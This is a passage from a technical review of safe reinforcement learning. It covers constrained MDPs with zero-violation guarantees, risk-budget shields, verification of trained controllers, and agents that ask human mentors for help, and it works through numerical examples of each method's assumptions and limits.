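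A policy's slack is the limit minus its expected cost. If the limit is 10, a baseline with an expected cost of 8 has a slack of 2. The Slater gap, ρ, is the largest slack of any policy, so if the lowest achievable expected cost is 3, ρ is 7. The proofs require the baseline's slack, ξ, to be above zero, because a learner with no slack cannot try anything whose cost is uncertain without risking going over the limit.

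After each episode the learner updates its estimates of the reward *R̂*(π) and the cost *Ĉ*(π) of every policy π. It then solves

maximise *R̂*(π) + *u*(π) subject to *Ĉ*(π) + *e*(π) ≤ *d*

Here *u*(π) is a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, which leads the learner to try policies it has little data on. The term *e*(π) is the margin of error in the cost, and it keeps the learner within the limit unless the cost estimate is off by more than *e*(π). Both terms shrink as data accumulate.

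At first this problem may have no solution. If the margin of error is 3, the baseline's upper estimate is about 11, so even the known safe policy fails the test. The learner therefore has to run the baseline until it has measured the baseline's cost accurately enough. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) works out how long this takes in a one-step version of the problem. The baseline's margin has to fall to ξ/2, which is 1 in this example. The estimate may then overstate the true cost by 1, and the constraint adds another 1, for a total of at most 8 + 1 + 1 = 10. The number of baseline runs grows with 1/ξ², so halving the slack ξ quadruples it, but it grows only with the logarithm of the total number of rounds.

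Even after that, the best policy may fail the test, because its true cost is often right at the limit. The proof therefore uses a mixture of the best policy and the baseline, which the learner never has to compute. Suppose the test's upper bound on cost is now 9 for the baseline and 13 for the best policy, whose true cost is 10. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability 1/4 and the baseline otherwise has a cost of at most 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 13 = 10, so it passes. The best policy's share rises towards 1 as the margins shrink. Until then, a larger reward bonus, which grows with 1/ξ, makes up for the missing share in the proof.

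Earlier algorithms solved the problem with a linear program that grows with the number of states, which makes it impractical for large problems. Kitamura and colleagues instead assume a linear MDP, in which each state-action pair has *m* known features and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. Their algorithm scores each action by adding an optimistic estimate of its reward to λ times a pessimistic estimate of its safety, and it chooses high-scoring actions more often. It searches for the smallest λ that satisfies the constraint, and if even the largest permitted λ fails, it runs the baseline policy. The best previous algorithm for linear MDPs violated the constraint during learning, and its computation grew like *T*^*H* for *T* episodes of *H* steps, which is 10³⁰ for 1,000 episodes of ten steps.

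Kitamura and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the algorithm runs meets the limit and the total regret is at most of the order of

*H*²√(*m*³*T*) + *m*³*H*⁴/ξ² + (*H*⁴/ξ)√(*m*⁵*T*)

The first term matches a standard bound for learning without a constraint, the second covers the episodes spent on the baseline, and the third is the extra regret due to pessimism. The bound is very loose. With ten features, ten steps and a slack of 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the third term alone exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first 100 billion episodes. The safety guarantee applies from the first episode. In simulations the algorithm had no violations, while the previous algorithm had some. The proof covers a single constraint and a fixed starting state.

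### The price of a small slack

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) lets an adversary change the losses (the opposite of rewards) in every episode. The transition probabilities are unknown but fixed, and the costs come from a fixed distribution, so the adversary can make a policy earn less reward but cannot make it more dangerous.

Their learner may consider policies that fail the pessimistic test, but it dilutes them with the baseline. If a new policy's worst plausible cost is *w* and the baseline's is *c*₀, the learner runs the baseline with probability

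λ = (*w* − *d*)/(*w* − *c*₀)

and otherwise runs the new policy for the whole episode. For *w* = 18, *d* = 10 and *c*₀ = 8, λ is 0.8, and the expected cost is at most 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 18 = 10. With a baseline cost of 9.9, λ would be about 0.99, and the learner would collect data on the new policy in only about one episode in 80.

The learner can avoid most of this delay by looking for a better baseline first. It estimates the Slater gap optimistically, finds a policy that might achieve it, and tests that policy in diluted form. It stops once the slack it can prove is at least half the largest slack that still seems possible. Zuo and Stradi show that the regret then grows like √*T*/ρ + 1/(ξρ), rather than √*T*/ξ without the search. For a million episodes with ξ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, ignoring all other factors, this gives 11,000 with the search and 100,000 without it.

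They also prove that no learner that meets the limit in every episode can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. The second term comes from a case with two promising actions, only one of which is safe. Until the learner knows which, it can try them with a total probability of only about ξ/ρ. Each attempt provides about ρ² of information, so an average episode provides about ξρ, and telling the actions apart takes about 1/(ξρ) episodes.

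Li and colleagues apply the same dilution to tasks with several objectives, such as efficiency and energy use, where the user states how much each one matters. In every episode, their first algorithm runs a main policy, plus one policy per objective to learn how well that objective can be achieved within the safety limits. All of these policies must meet the limits. The second algorithm explores once without knowing the user's preference, and can then use the data to compute a safe policy for any preference. Both algorithms can limit the expected cost of a whole episode or of single steps.

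| Work | How performance depends on *T*, ξ and ρ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Kitamura and colleagues | Total regret: √*T*/ξ + 1/ξ² | None, with probability 1 − δ |
| Zuo and Stradi | Total regret: √*T*/ρ + 1/(ξρ) | None, with probability 1 − δ |
| Li and colleagues | Shortfall of the final policy: 1/(ξ²√*T*) | None, with probability 1 − δ |

### What "zero violation" covers

In all three papers, the absence of violations means that

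P(E[*C* | πₜ] ≤ *d* for every episode *t*) ≥ 1 − δ

where πₜ is the policy in episode *t*. The expectation inside the brackets averages over everything that could happen in the episode, so it does not limit what actually happens. With a limit of 0.001 falls per trip, a robot could fall 1,000 times in a million trips without a single violation in this sense.

This is still stricter than Zuo and He's bound on total violation, because each episode has to meet the limit separately. But an episode's good and bad possible outcomes offset each other.

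Dilution loosens the term's meaning further. In the example with λ = 0.8, the learner used one episode in five to run a policy whose expected cost could be as high as 18. If it is that high, those episodes have almost twice the permitted cost on average. The proof counts no violation because πₜ includes the random draw that selects the policy, so the limit applies to the average over both possible draws and not to each policy separately.

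As in the safe-set proofs, δ covers the whole learning period. With δ at 5%, there is up to a 5% chance that at least one policy breaks the limit, and in that case the theorem does not bound how many do or by how much.

A designer can set a stricter requirement by constraining every action the agent takes. According to Kitamura and colleagues, such instantaneous constraints can be too conservative, since a drone may use a lot of power for a moment as long as it does not drain its battery.

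### Shields with a risk budget

A shield sits between the agent and the environment and blocks any action whose risk, computed from a model, is too high. The strictest version allows an action only if the agent can be certain of avoiding failure afterwards, which rules out the ledge. Limiting the risk of each action ignores how often the agent takes that risk, which is the same weakness that Moldovan and Abbeel found in safe sets.

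Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shield that limits the total probability *p* of ever reaching an unsafe state. They first compute the minimum reachable risk β(*s*) of each state, which is the probability of an accident if the agent does everything it can from there to avoid one. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere

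β(*s*) = min over *a* of Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) β(*s*′)

A computer can start with a risk of zero for every safe state and apply this equation repeatedly, but the results approach β from below, so stopping early would understate the risk. The researchers therefore use a variant called interval iteration, which gives an upper bound as close to β as the designer likes.

The shield then adds a risk budget *b* to the state, starting at *p*. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a new budget *b*(*s*′) for each state that might follow. The choice has to satisfy two conditions:

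*b*(*s*′) ≥ β(*s*′) for every possible *s*′, and Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*′) ≤ *b*

The first condition ensures that the agent can always stay within its budget from the next state onwards. The second prevents the budget from rising on average. An unsafe state has β = 1, so the budget there must be 1. Since the average budget starts at *p* and never rises, the probability of an accident cannot exceed *p*.

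Suppose a robot with a risk budget of 1% can take a risk-free detour or a shortcut. On the shortcut, it has a 90% chance of reaching the goal directly and a 10% chance of hitting a slippery patch. From the patch, it can walk carefully, with a 5% risk of falling, or quickly, with a 20% risk.

The minimum risk of the patch is 5%, so the minimum risk of the shortcut is 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%. This is within the 1% budget, so the shield allows the shortcut. The goal needs no budget, so the robot can assign up to 1%/0.1 = 10% to the patch. If it lands there, it may walk carefully. It may not always walk quickly, but it can walk quickly with probability 1/3 and carefully otherwise, since 1/3 × 20% + 2/3 × 5% = 10%. With this mix, its total risk is 0.1 × 10% = 1%. The strictest kind of shield would have allowed only the detour.

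The guarantee holds for every policy that chooses its actions from the state and the remaining budget, even an untrained one, so it applies both during and after training. If the values of β are exact, the best shielded policy is also the best of all policies that satisfy the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say that an earlier probabilistic shield had no formal guarantee and could exceed its limit in practice.

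They tested their shield with a standard learning algorithm, PPO, in six simulated tasks. The smallest had 81 states, and the largest, a version of Pacman, had more than 100,000 even after they left the coins, which don't affect safety, out of the risk model. The risk limits ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training in every task, and it earned more reward than two popular methods that add the constraint to the learning objective.

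In two tasks the agent had to cross a grid with lava, and each move had a 4% chance of going in a different direction. Unshielded PPO learned almost at once to head straight for the goal. The shielded agent took much longer because it had to find a bridge or a way around. Its 1% limit still permits an average of one fall into the lava per 100 episodes, even during training.

The researchers gave the shield the true probabilities, so these results show that the method works when its model is right. Random moves in the grid tasks were also common, at 4% or 10%, so the tests provide little evidence about rare ones. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the probabilities relevant to safety is a strong assumption.

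### Episodes that end at a random time

The shield limits the probability of ever having an accident, whereas some other methods limit the probability of being in an unsafe state at any given step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) shows why a per-step limit can be inadequate. If the same small chance of an accident recurs at every step, the risk accumulates, just as it does over many episodes, until an accident is almost certain. The argument applies only if the risk continues indefinitely, and most tasks end.

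Mazumdar and colleagues therefore build the end of the task into the definition. An episode stops when the agent reaches a goal state or an unsafe one, and a starting state is *p*-safe under a policy if the probability of reaching an unsafe state first is at most *p*. The length of the episode is random because it depends on what happens along the way. (This differs from the earlier use of "*p*-safe", which described the least risky policy and had no goal.)

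Let κ(*x*, *a*) be the probability that action *a* in state *x* leads directly to an unsafe state. The probability *S*(*x*) of an accident before the goal then satisfies

*S*(*x*) = E[κ(*x*, *a*) + Σ P(*y* | *x*, *a*) *S*(*y*)]

where the sum covers the states *y* in which the episode continues. This makes the accident probability an expected total cost, with κ as the cost of each step. If the probabilities are known, a linear program can find the best *p*-safe policy. For the delivery robot, κ is 0.0001 on each of ten steps, so *S* is about 0.001 at the start of the ledge.

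When the probabilities are unknown, Mazumdar and colleagues use an optimistic learning algorithm that, with high confidence, stays within *p* during learning. The algorithm needs a safe baseline policy, which they construct rather than assume. They call an action safe if it cannot lead directly to an unsafe state. The baseline takes safe actions in states next to unsafe ones, and the agent can explore freely elsewhere.

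The construction would not work on the ledge. Every step there can end in a slip, so the only safe action is to stand still. A robot that stands still never ends the episode, but the method assumes that every policy does so within a known maximum number of steps.

### Checking a finished controller

Bacci and Parker's *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents MOSAIC, an algorithm that assesses a trained neural-network controller without changing it. MOSAIC bounds the probability that the controller will fail within a set number of steps.

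MOSAIC needs a known, deterministic model of the environment and a fault model, which adds randomness by giving the probability that each action goes wrong, for example that it has no effect or happens twice. For a single starting position, a computer could list every possible sequence of faults. A real controller can start from infinitely many positions, so the algorithm groups them into boxes, each covering a range of values for every variable. It divides the boxes until the network chooses the same action throughout each part, then works out where each part could end up.

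Suppose a robot starts between 8.0 and 8.5 metres along a platform that ends at 10.2 metres. The controller moves it forward one metre, with a 10% chance that the move happens twice. After one step the robot is between 9.0 and 9.5 metres with probability 0.9 and between 10.0 and 10.5 metres with probability 0.1. Part of the second range lies beyond the edge, so MOSAIC counts all of it as failure and bounds the risk at 10%. This is too high for a robot that started at 8.1 metres, which would reach at most 10.1 metres and stay on the platform. If the algorithm splits the starting box at 8.2 metres, the bound falls to zero for the lower part and stays at 10% for the upper part.

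The boxes and their transitions form an ordinary MDP in which an imagined adversary picks the worst part of each box. Bacci and Parker prove that the highest failure probability in this MDP is at least the controller's true failure probability. They apply the method to two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a pendulum.

### When the model or the baseline is wrong

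If the designer leaves slips out of the model, a shield is no better than a safe set, even when its computations are correct for that model. β is then zero all along the ledge, so the shield allows the short route even with a budget of zero. MOSAIC has the same weakness. If its fault model contains only failed and repeated actions, it omits sideways slips, and the upper bound for a controller on the ledge could be zero.

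A baseline can be wrong in a similar way. If the limit is one accident per 1,000 trips and the baseline has completed 1,000 trips without an accident, the rule of three implies that its true rate could be as high as three per 1,000. At that rate, even using only the baseline would break the limit, and so would the mixtures that depend on it.

Li and colleagues address part of this problem with a test for baselines that are safe but whose costs are unknown. The learner runs the baseline until the estimated gap between its cost and the limit is at least three times the margin of error, then uses a cautious estimate of the cost. For a yes-or-no accident with a limit of 0.001, in a project with a billion episodes and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 113 million episodes without an accident. By the rule of three, 6,000 accident-free episodes would be enough to show that the rate is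 below half the limit. The formula requires far more because its margin of error has to hold for any cost between 0 and 1 and does not narrow when accidents are rare.

The test also assumes that the baseline is safe, so if it is not, the learner will find out only by having accidents. For designers without a safe policy, Li and colleagues offer a version that searches for one. It may break the limit during the search, but the total violation stays below a bound that, apart from logarithmic factors, does not grow with the number of episodes.

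Designers usually handle gaps in the model by planning for the worst probability in an interval around each estimate, as in a robust MDP. After 1,000 clean trips, a shield using the upper end of the interval (0.0003 per step, as before) would put the risk of the short route at about 0.3%. With a risk budget of 0.1%, it would let the robot take that route on at most a third of its trips. Unlike some methods in the previous section, this approach does not require the designer to know the smallest probability that matters.

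Li and colleagues build such intervals into their algorithms. They set the half-width of each interval to

√(2 ln(2*kTH*|*S*|²|*A*|/δ)/*N*)

where *k* is the number of objectives and *N* is the number of times the learner has taken the action in that state at that step of the episode. A state that the learner has never visited counts as having the highest possible cost.

These intervals are very wide for rare events. With one objective, 30 states, four actions, 20 steps, a million episodes and 95% confidence, the interval after 10,000 clean trips along the ledge still includes a slip probability of about 7.6% per step. The learner therefore has to assume a 55% chance of falling on the short route. If the accident probability may be at most 0.001 and the baseline's is zero, the dilution rule lets the robot use the ledge on about one trip in 550. Narrowing the interval to 0.0001 would take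 more than five billion visits to each cell. Intervals designed for rare outcomes shrink much faster, roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, as in the rule of three.

Intervals can cover only differences that the model can express. A linear MDP treats floor tiles with the same features as identical, so a learner that uses this model would miss a loose tile, as would a learner that relies on analogies.

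## Proofs for learners that can ask for help

Someone who knows about the loose tile can tell the robot to step around it, so the robot doesn't have to fall or use a special sensor to find out. Several proofs assume the learner has such a mentor, who takes over the dangerous part of exploration. A learner that asks for help at every step is as safe as its mentor but never becomes independent. The goal is therefore to prove that the learner can do about as well as its mentor while asking on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero.

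### Deferring when there is something to learn

After proving that asymptotically optimal agents destroy or incapacitate themselves, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. Mentee assigns probabilities to possible environments and to possible mentor policies. On most steps, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under those probabilities. On the other steps, the mentor picks the action and Mentee observes the result.

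Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more. The information gain of a stretch of *m* steps under the mentor is a measure of how far Mentee's beliefs would move (the KL divergence between its beliefs afterwards and its beliefs before). The probability of deferring is

β = Σₘ Σₖ [1/(*m*²(*m* + 1))] · min(1, η · IG(*m*, *k*)/*m*)

where *k* runs from 0 to *m* − 1, IG(*m*, *k*) is the gain that Mentee expected *k* steps ago from *m* steps of mentoring, and η is a constant set by the designer. The weights add up to 1, so β is never above 1. The formula includes recent values of the expected gain so that deferring stays likely for long enough to let the mentor complete a course of action.

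With probability 1, β goes to zero. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can't gain infinite information, as it would if β kept returning to some fixed positive level. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn. It also learns to predict the results of its own policy, and it follows whichever policy it expects to earn the most. Its long-run value is therefore at least the mentor's, and can be higher.

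Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with irreversible traps. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 on every step after the agent entered it. The sources of positive reward were at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor. It also beat the Thompson sampling agent, BayesExp and Inq, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. Traps were common and the mentor knew all of them, so the experiment could not show what happens when the mentor has missed a hazard.

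The theorems do not guarantee that Mentee survives. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but it may still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it has generalised badly. Information gain is also a poor guide to rare outcomes. For an action with two possible results, Cohen and colleagues show that after *n* trials, the information expected from one more is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. After 10,000 steps along the ledge without a slip, Mentee would expect to learn little from another, so it would have almost stopped asking about the ledge.

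### A mentor who never takes a harmful action

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves how fast such a learner can improve, but under stronger assumptions. The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and the agent starts with a finite list of *N* hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the transition probabilities and the mentor's behaviour.

The mentor has to be "ε-sane" under every hypothesis, meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run. It must also take an optimal action with probability greater than ε in every state to count as ε-sane. Such a mentor can be mediocre, and even one that acts at random may qualify if nothing in the environment does lasting harm.

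At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and begins to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. It deletes any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would sometimes take that action in that state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be harmless, because sane mentors never take harmful ones. If not, the agent delegates the step to the mentor. The argument fails only if the agent has deleted the true hypothesis, and a low threshold keeps the chance of that small.

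An agent with a discount factor of γ has an effective horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proves a bound on the total number of delegations that grows as the fourth root of this horizon, and a bound on the share of the optimal reward the agent loses that shrinks at the same rate. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the first bound becomes ten times larger and the second ten times smaller. Both bounds get worse as the number of hypotheses, *N*, grows, roughly in proportion to *N*^1.5. Unlike a learner that only imitates, the agent approaches the optimal policy even when the mentor is far from optimal.

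Sanity is a demanding requirement in a stochastic environment. If a fall is permanent and the robot could have taken the long route, one step along the ledge slightly lowers the best achievable long-run reward. A mentor who takes that step even occasionally is not sane. The definition in effect imposes an almost-sure constraint that few human experts could meet as mentors.

### Pessimism about new situations

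Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, study the same broad class of environments that Mentee faces, but their agent hands over control when its prospects look poor. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs allow for rewards as low as −*L*. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees little benefit in trying anything new and a risk of large losses.

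If the agent assigns probability *p* to receiving −*L* forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*. It hands control to a mentor whenever that value falls to −1 or below, which must happen once *p* reaches 2/(*L* + 1), or 0.2% when *L* = 999. It also does so at random times, with a probability that falls as *t*^(−1/3), to learn what the mentors can do. The agent comes to match or beat its best mentor on all but about *T*^(2/3) of the first *T* steps.

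The safety theorem concerns events that a short computer program can recognise in the agent's history. If *L* is large enough, the agent's own choice of action never triggers such an event before a mentor has done so. Each additional bit in the program doubles the *L* required. The guarantee covers only what the agent's actions bring about by themselves, so it would stop the robot from being the first to step sideways off the ledge, but not from slipping during a forward step that the mentors take too.

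Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly, and that the agent avoids new opportunities as well as new dangers. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) examines the effect of replacing the ideal predictor with a learned one. If the two predictors' probabilities for whole trajectories differ by at most *b*, and planning adds an error of at most ζ, both predictors lead to the same decision about whether to defer as long as the ideal value is more than (*L* + 1)*b* + ζ away from the threshold. With *L* = 999, a prediction error of 0.001 makes the decision unreliable for any value within one point of the threshold. A larger *L* protects against more events but requires a more accurate predictor.

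### Multiplying the chances of survival

The agents above all compute with probabilities over whole environments, which is rarely practical. Plaut and colleagues avoid this in their 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe, the source of the impossibility theorem about asking too seldom. Each payoff μₜ(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) is the chance that action *y*ₜ on input *x*ₜ avoids catastrophe in round *t*, given that none has happened before, so the payoffs can be multiplied even if the rounds are not independent. If π is the mentor's policy, the regret is

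*R* = ∏ₜ μₜ(*x*ₜ, π(*x*ₜ)) − ∏ₜ μₜ(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)

The usual standard in learning theory is only that the average regret per round goes to zero, which is far too weak here. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent adds a risk of 1/√*T* in every round. Over 100 rounds, the added risk is 10% per round, and the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 38,000. Over 10,000 rounds, the added risk falls to 1% per round, as the standard requires, but the chance of survival is practically zero. The total regret has to go to zero as *T* grows, so the added risk per round must shrink faster than 1/*T*.

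The assumption that lets the agent apply the mentor's answers to similar inputs is called local generalisation. For any two inputs *x* and *x*′,

|μₜ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μₜ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · distance(*x*, *x*′)

Here *L* is a constant that the agent does not need to know. The left side compares the effects of two actions at the same input *x*, the mentor's action for *x* and the mentor's action for *x*′. The inequality therefore restricts anything only when those two actions differ.

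### How the algorithm decides

Suppose a robot measures how wet the floor is on a scale from 0 to 1. Its mentor goes on when the floor is dry enough and turns back above some threshold, which the robot does not know. The algorithm starts with a finite list of candidate policies, here a list of possible thresholds, and gives them equal weights. In each round it does the following:

1. With a fixed small probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer. This is a version of a standard method called Hedge.
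2. Otherwise it picks a candidate at random, with heavier candidates more likely, and notes the action that candidate recommends.
3. It finds the most similar recorded input for which the mentor took the same action. If even that input is too far away, it asks the mentor and records the answer. If not, it takes the recommended action.

For a million rounds and a single measurement, the paper's formulas set the probability of a random question at 10% and the largest permitted distance at 0.0001. If a candidate recommends going on at a wetness of 0.612, and the closest recorded input at which the mentor went on is 0.598, the robot asks. If the closest is 0.61195, the robot goes on. If the mentor would have turned back at 0.612, local generalisation limits the added risk to 0.0001 × *L*.

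Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and the familiarity check limits the harm from each one. The table shows their combined effect for one measurement and *L* = 1, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Rounds | Mistakes | Largest added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10% |
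| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 3% |

A longer task leads to more mistakes, but the harm from each one falls faster than their number rises. Within a single run, risk only accumulates, so a robot does not become safer overall as it keeps working. A robot with a longer task has to apply a stricter standard of similarity from the first round.

### Who chooses the inputs

The result depends on how simple the mentor's policy is and how much control an adversary has over the inputs. An adversary that picks each input exactly can exploit even the rule about wet floors. If the mentor went on at 0.5 and turned back at 0.7, the adversary presents 0.6. Whatever the answer, it then presents the midpoint of the remaining gap, and keeps repeating this. The robot has to guess every time, so the number of mistakes has no limit.

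A smoothed adversary chooses a probability distribution, and the input is drawn at random from it. The distribution may depend on everything that has happened so far, but it may not make any region more than 1/σ times as likely as a fixed baseline does, usually the uniform distribution. With σ = 0.1, an input has at most a 1% chance of falling in a gap of width 0.001. As the robot learns, the region it is still unsure about shrinks, and the adversary becomes less able to target it.

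Plaut and colleagues prove their guarantee in both cases. Against an exact adversary, the class of possible mentor policies must have finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on even the best learner. Against a smoothed adversary, finite VC dimension is enough, meaning the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of two actions is finite. The class of single-threshold rules has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. The class of mentor policies used to prove their impossibility theorem meets neither condition.

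Smoothing still allows an unusual input to appear only once in a million rounds. When one appears, the familiarity check will normally make the robot ask for help. This protects the robot better against rare situations than against rare results of familiar ones.

### Irreversible environments with infinitely many states

In the 2024 model, the agent's actions don't affect the inputs it receives, and its only goal is to avoid catastrophe. The paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no second attempt. Plaut and colleagues proved that it could in their 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2026. Their proof has three steps.

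These proofs start with an ordinary learner that finds out the correct action after every round. The modified learner asks for the correct action in only a random share of rounds, learns from those, and ignores the rest. If the original learner makes at most five mistakes, a version that asks 1% of the time makes at most about 500 on average, because asking 100 times less often makes the bound 100 times larger.

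Adding the familiarity check then turns any learner that makes few mistakes into one whose total added risk of catastrophe goes to zero. The earlier paper proved this only for its own version of Hedge.

The same algorithm is used for MDPs. The agent never sees the payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever they are, and its bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The proof can therefore choose payoffs that represent transition probabilities and use them to bound how far the agent's states drift from those the mentor would have visited. If the total added risk is at most *R*, the agent's expected reward over *T* steps falls short of the mentor's by at most (*T* + 1)*R*. The agent and the mentor are compared on separate runs, so if the agent falls into a trap, the reward it loses on every later step counts towards the shortfall.

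The number of states may be infinite, which matters because a real robot hardly ever sees exactly the same situation twice. The cost is a heavy dependence on the number of measurements *n* that describe a state. Both the lost reward and the number of questions grow like *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)). Leaving out constants again, this gives:

| Measurements | Share of steps with a question after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
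|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

A camera image has thousands of measurements, so in practice the theorem would allow a robot with a camera to ask for help all the time. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for use and that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" for large *n*. They suggest starting with a set of recorded examples, so that the agent would not need to cover the whole space with questions. They also note that an earlier result for infinite MDPs in which every mistake is recoverable has exactly the same exponent, so irreversibility is not the cause of the slow rate.

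### Doing nothing instead of asking

Liaw and Plaut point out that providing a supervisor for every deployed system may be impractical, and that an agent may have to stay safe by itself until help arrives. In their model, an agent without help can abstain and receive a reward of zero.

Their learner sets a trusted region around the familiar input and divides it into small cells. The region's radius grows only as ln *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, so for a million rounds it is about 14. The learner always abstains outside the region. Inside, it commits to its existing policy until the rewards in a cell show that this does harm, and then it always abstains in that cell. If rewards change by at most one point per unit of distance, each attempt has an expected loss of at most about 14 points, which is small when averaged over a million rounds.

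The learner misses opportunities on far-off inputs. In the earlier example, where the distance exceeds *z* with probability 1/*z*, about 72,000 of a million inputs lie outside the region, and the learner gives up as much as one point on each. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the share outside the region shrinks as *T* grows. The learner needs to know *L* and the noise level, and it learns about bad cells by taking losses in them. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model contains no unconditional catastrophe, because any given loss becomes minor if the task is long enough.

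### What the mentor misses

A mentor who has never slipped on the ledge may walk there every day. An agent that copies this mentor perfectly has the same risk of falling and zero regret relative to the mentor. Local generalisation does not reveal the risk either, because the mentor takes the same action all along the ledge, so the left side of the inequality is zero however dangerous that action is.

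Plaut and colleagues accept that a small regret means little if the mentor is unsafe. They reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application that has no such mentor. A mentor's safety is hard to check when failures are rare. By the rule of three, it would take about three million trips without a fall to show with 95% confidence that a mentor falls less than once in a million trips.

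A mentor's ignorance of danger does less harm when the mentor acts for the agent than when it only approves or blocks the agent's actions. Cohen and colleagues would prefer a mentor who can recognise and block dangerous actions, when one is available, because that interferes least with the agent. But they expect that in complex environments a mentor will often avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without knowing that it is dangerous. Deferring to this mentor protects the agent, but the mentor might approve the same sequence if the agent asked for permission.

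Another difficulty is that all of these models assume the mentor responds before the step is over. Plaut and colleagues have in mind settings where a person is already present, such as a doctor overseeing a surgical robot or a backup driver in a car. If no one is present, the agent needs something safe to do while it waits. A delivery robot can stand still, but a car in fast traffic cannot, so the assumption that the agent can safely abstain also fails there.

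The agent also has to recognise when it needs help. Plaut and colleagues discuss a case in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. If the agent measures similarity by size alone, a spot of 3.1 mm looks almost the same as one of 3 mm, and local generalisation fails. They argue that a better description of the two spots would place them far apart, and that the agent needs only the distance to the nearest recorded case, not the description itself. They acknowledge that their proof assumes perfect distances and that detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still a major open problem. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut adds that researchers have studied such detection widely for tasks like image classification but less for agents.

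The 2024 paper proves that without this assumption, no agent can reliably avoid catastrophe while asking few questions, even when the adversary is smoothed and the class of mentor policies is simple. The safety of the robot in the corridor therefore depends on how distance is measured. If a loose tile looks just like the firm ones on the robot's camera, the distance between them is close to zero, and the robot steps on the loose tile without asking, even when the mentor knows that it is loose.

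## Experiments that count failures during training

The proofs so far depend on assumptions that few working projects can check, such as having a complete list of possible transitions or a mentor who knows every hazard. Experiments with neural networks usually drop these assumptions and count failures during training instead. Their results depend on how random the test environment is.

The Atari games from the first section show that deterministic tests can be very misleading. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado and colleagues set the "stickiness", the chance that the game repeats the previous action, at 25%. Each change of action then has a 75% chance of taking effect on time, and the chance that ten in a row all do so is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Agents that had only memorised a sequence of actions lost most of their score, while agents that reacted to the screen kept much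 more. The test exposes fragile policies, but it measures scores rather than failures, and its disturbances are too frequent to represent rare risks.

### Catastrophes that drop out of memory

An agent can also learn to avoid a danger and then forget it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) studies this in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the return from taking each action in each state. A DQN learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. As the agent gets better at avoiding catastrophes, they disappear from the recent data. Each update changes the network's estimates for many states at once, so without those examples the policy can drift back towards the old mistake. A heavier penalty doesn't help, because it disappears from the buffer along with the catastrophe it was attached to. Keeping all past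 experience only delays the problem, since catastrophes become an ever smaller share of the data.

To show the effect, the researchers built a game about a player on a hill. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward at each step equals that position. Each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The player falls and dies if it goes past either end. A good policy moves left above some position and right below it. The DQN quickly found such a policy, but with further training it switched to moving right everywhere. In the pole-balancing task Cart-Pole, the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

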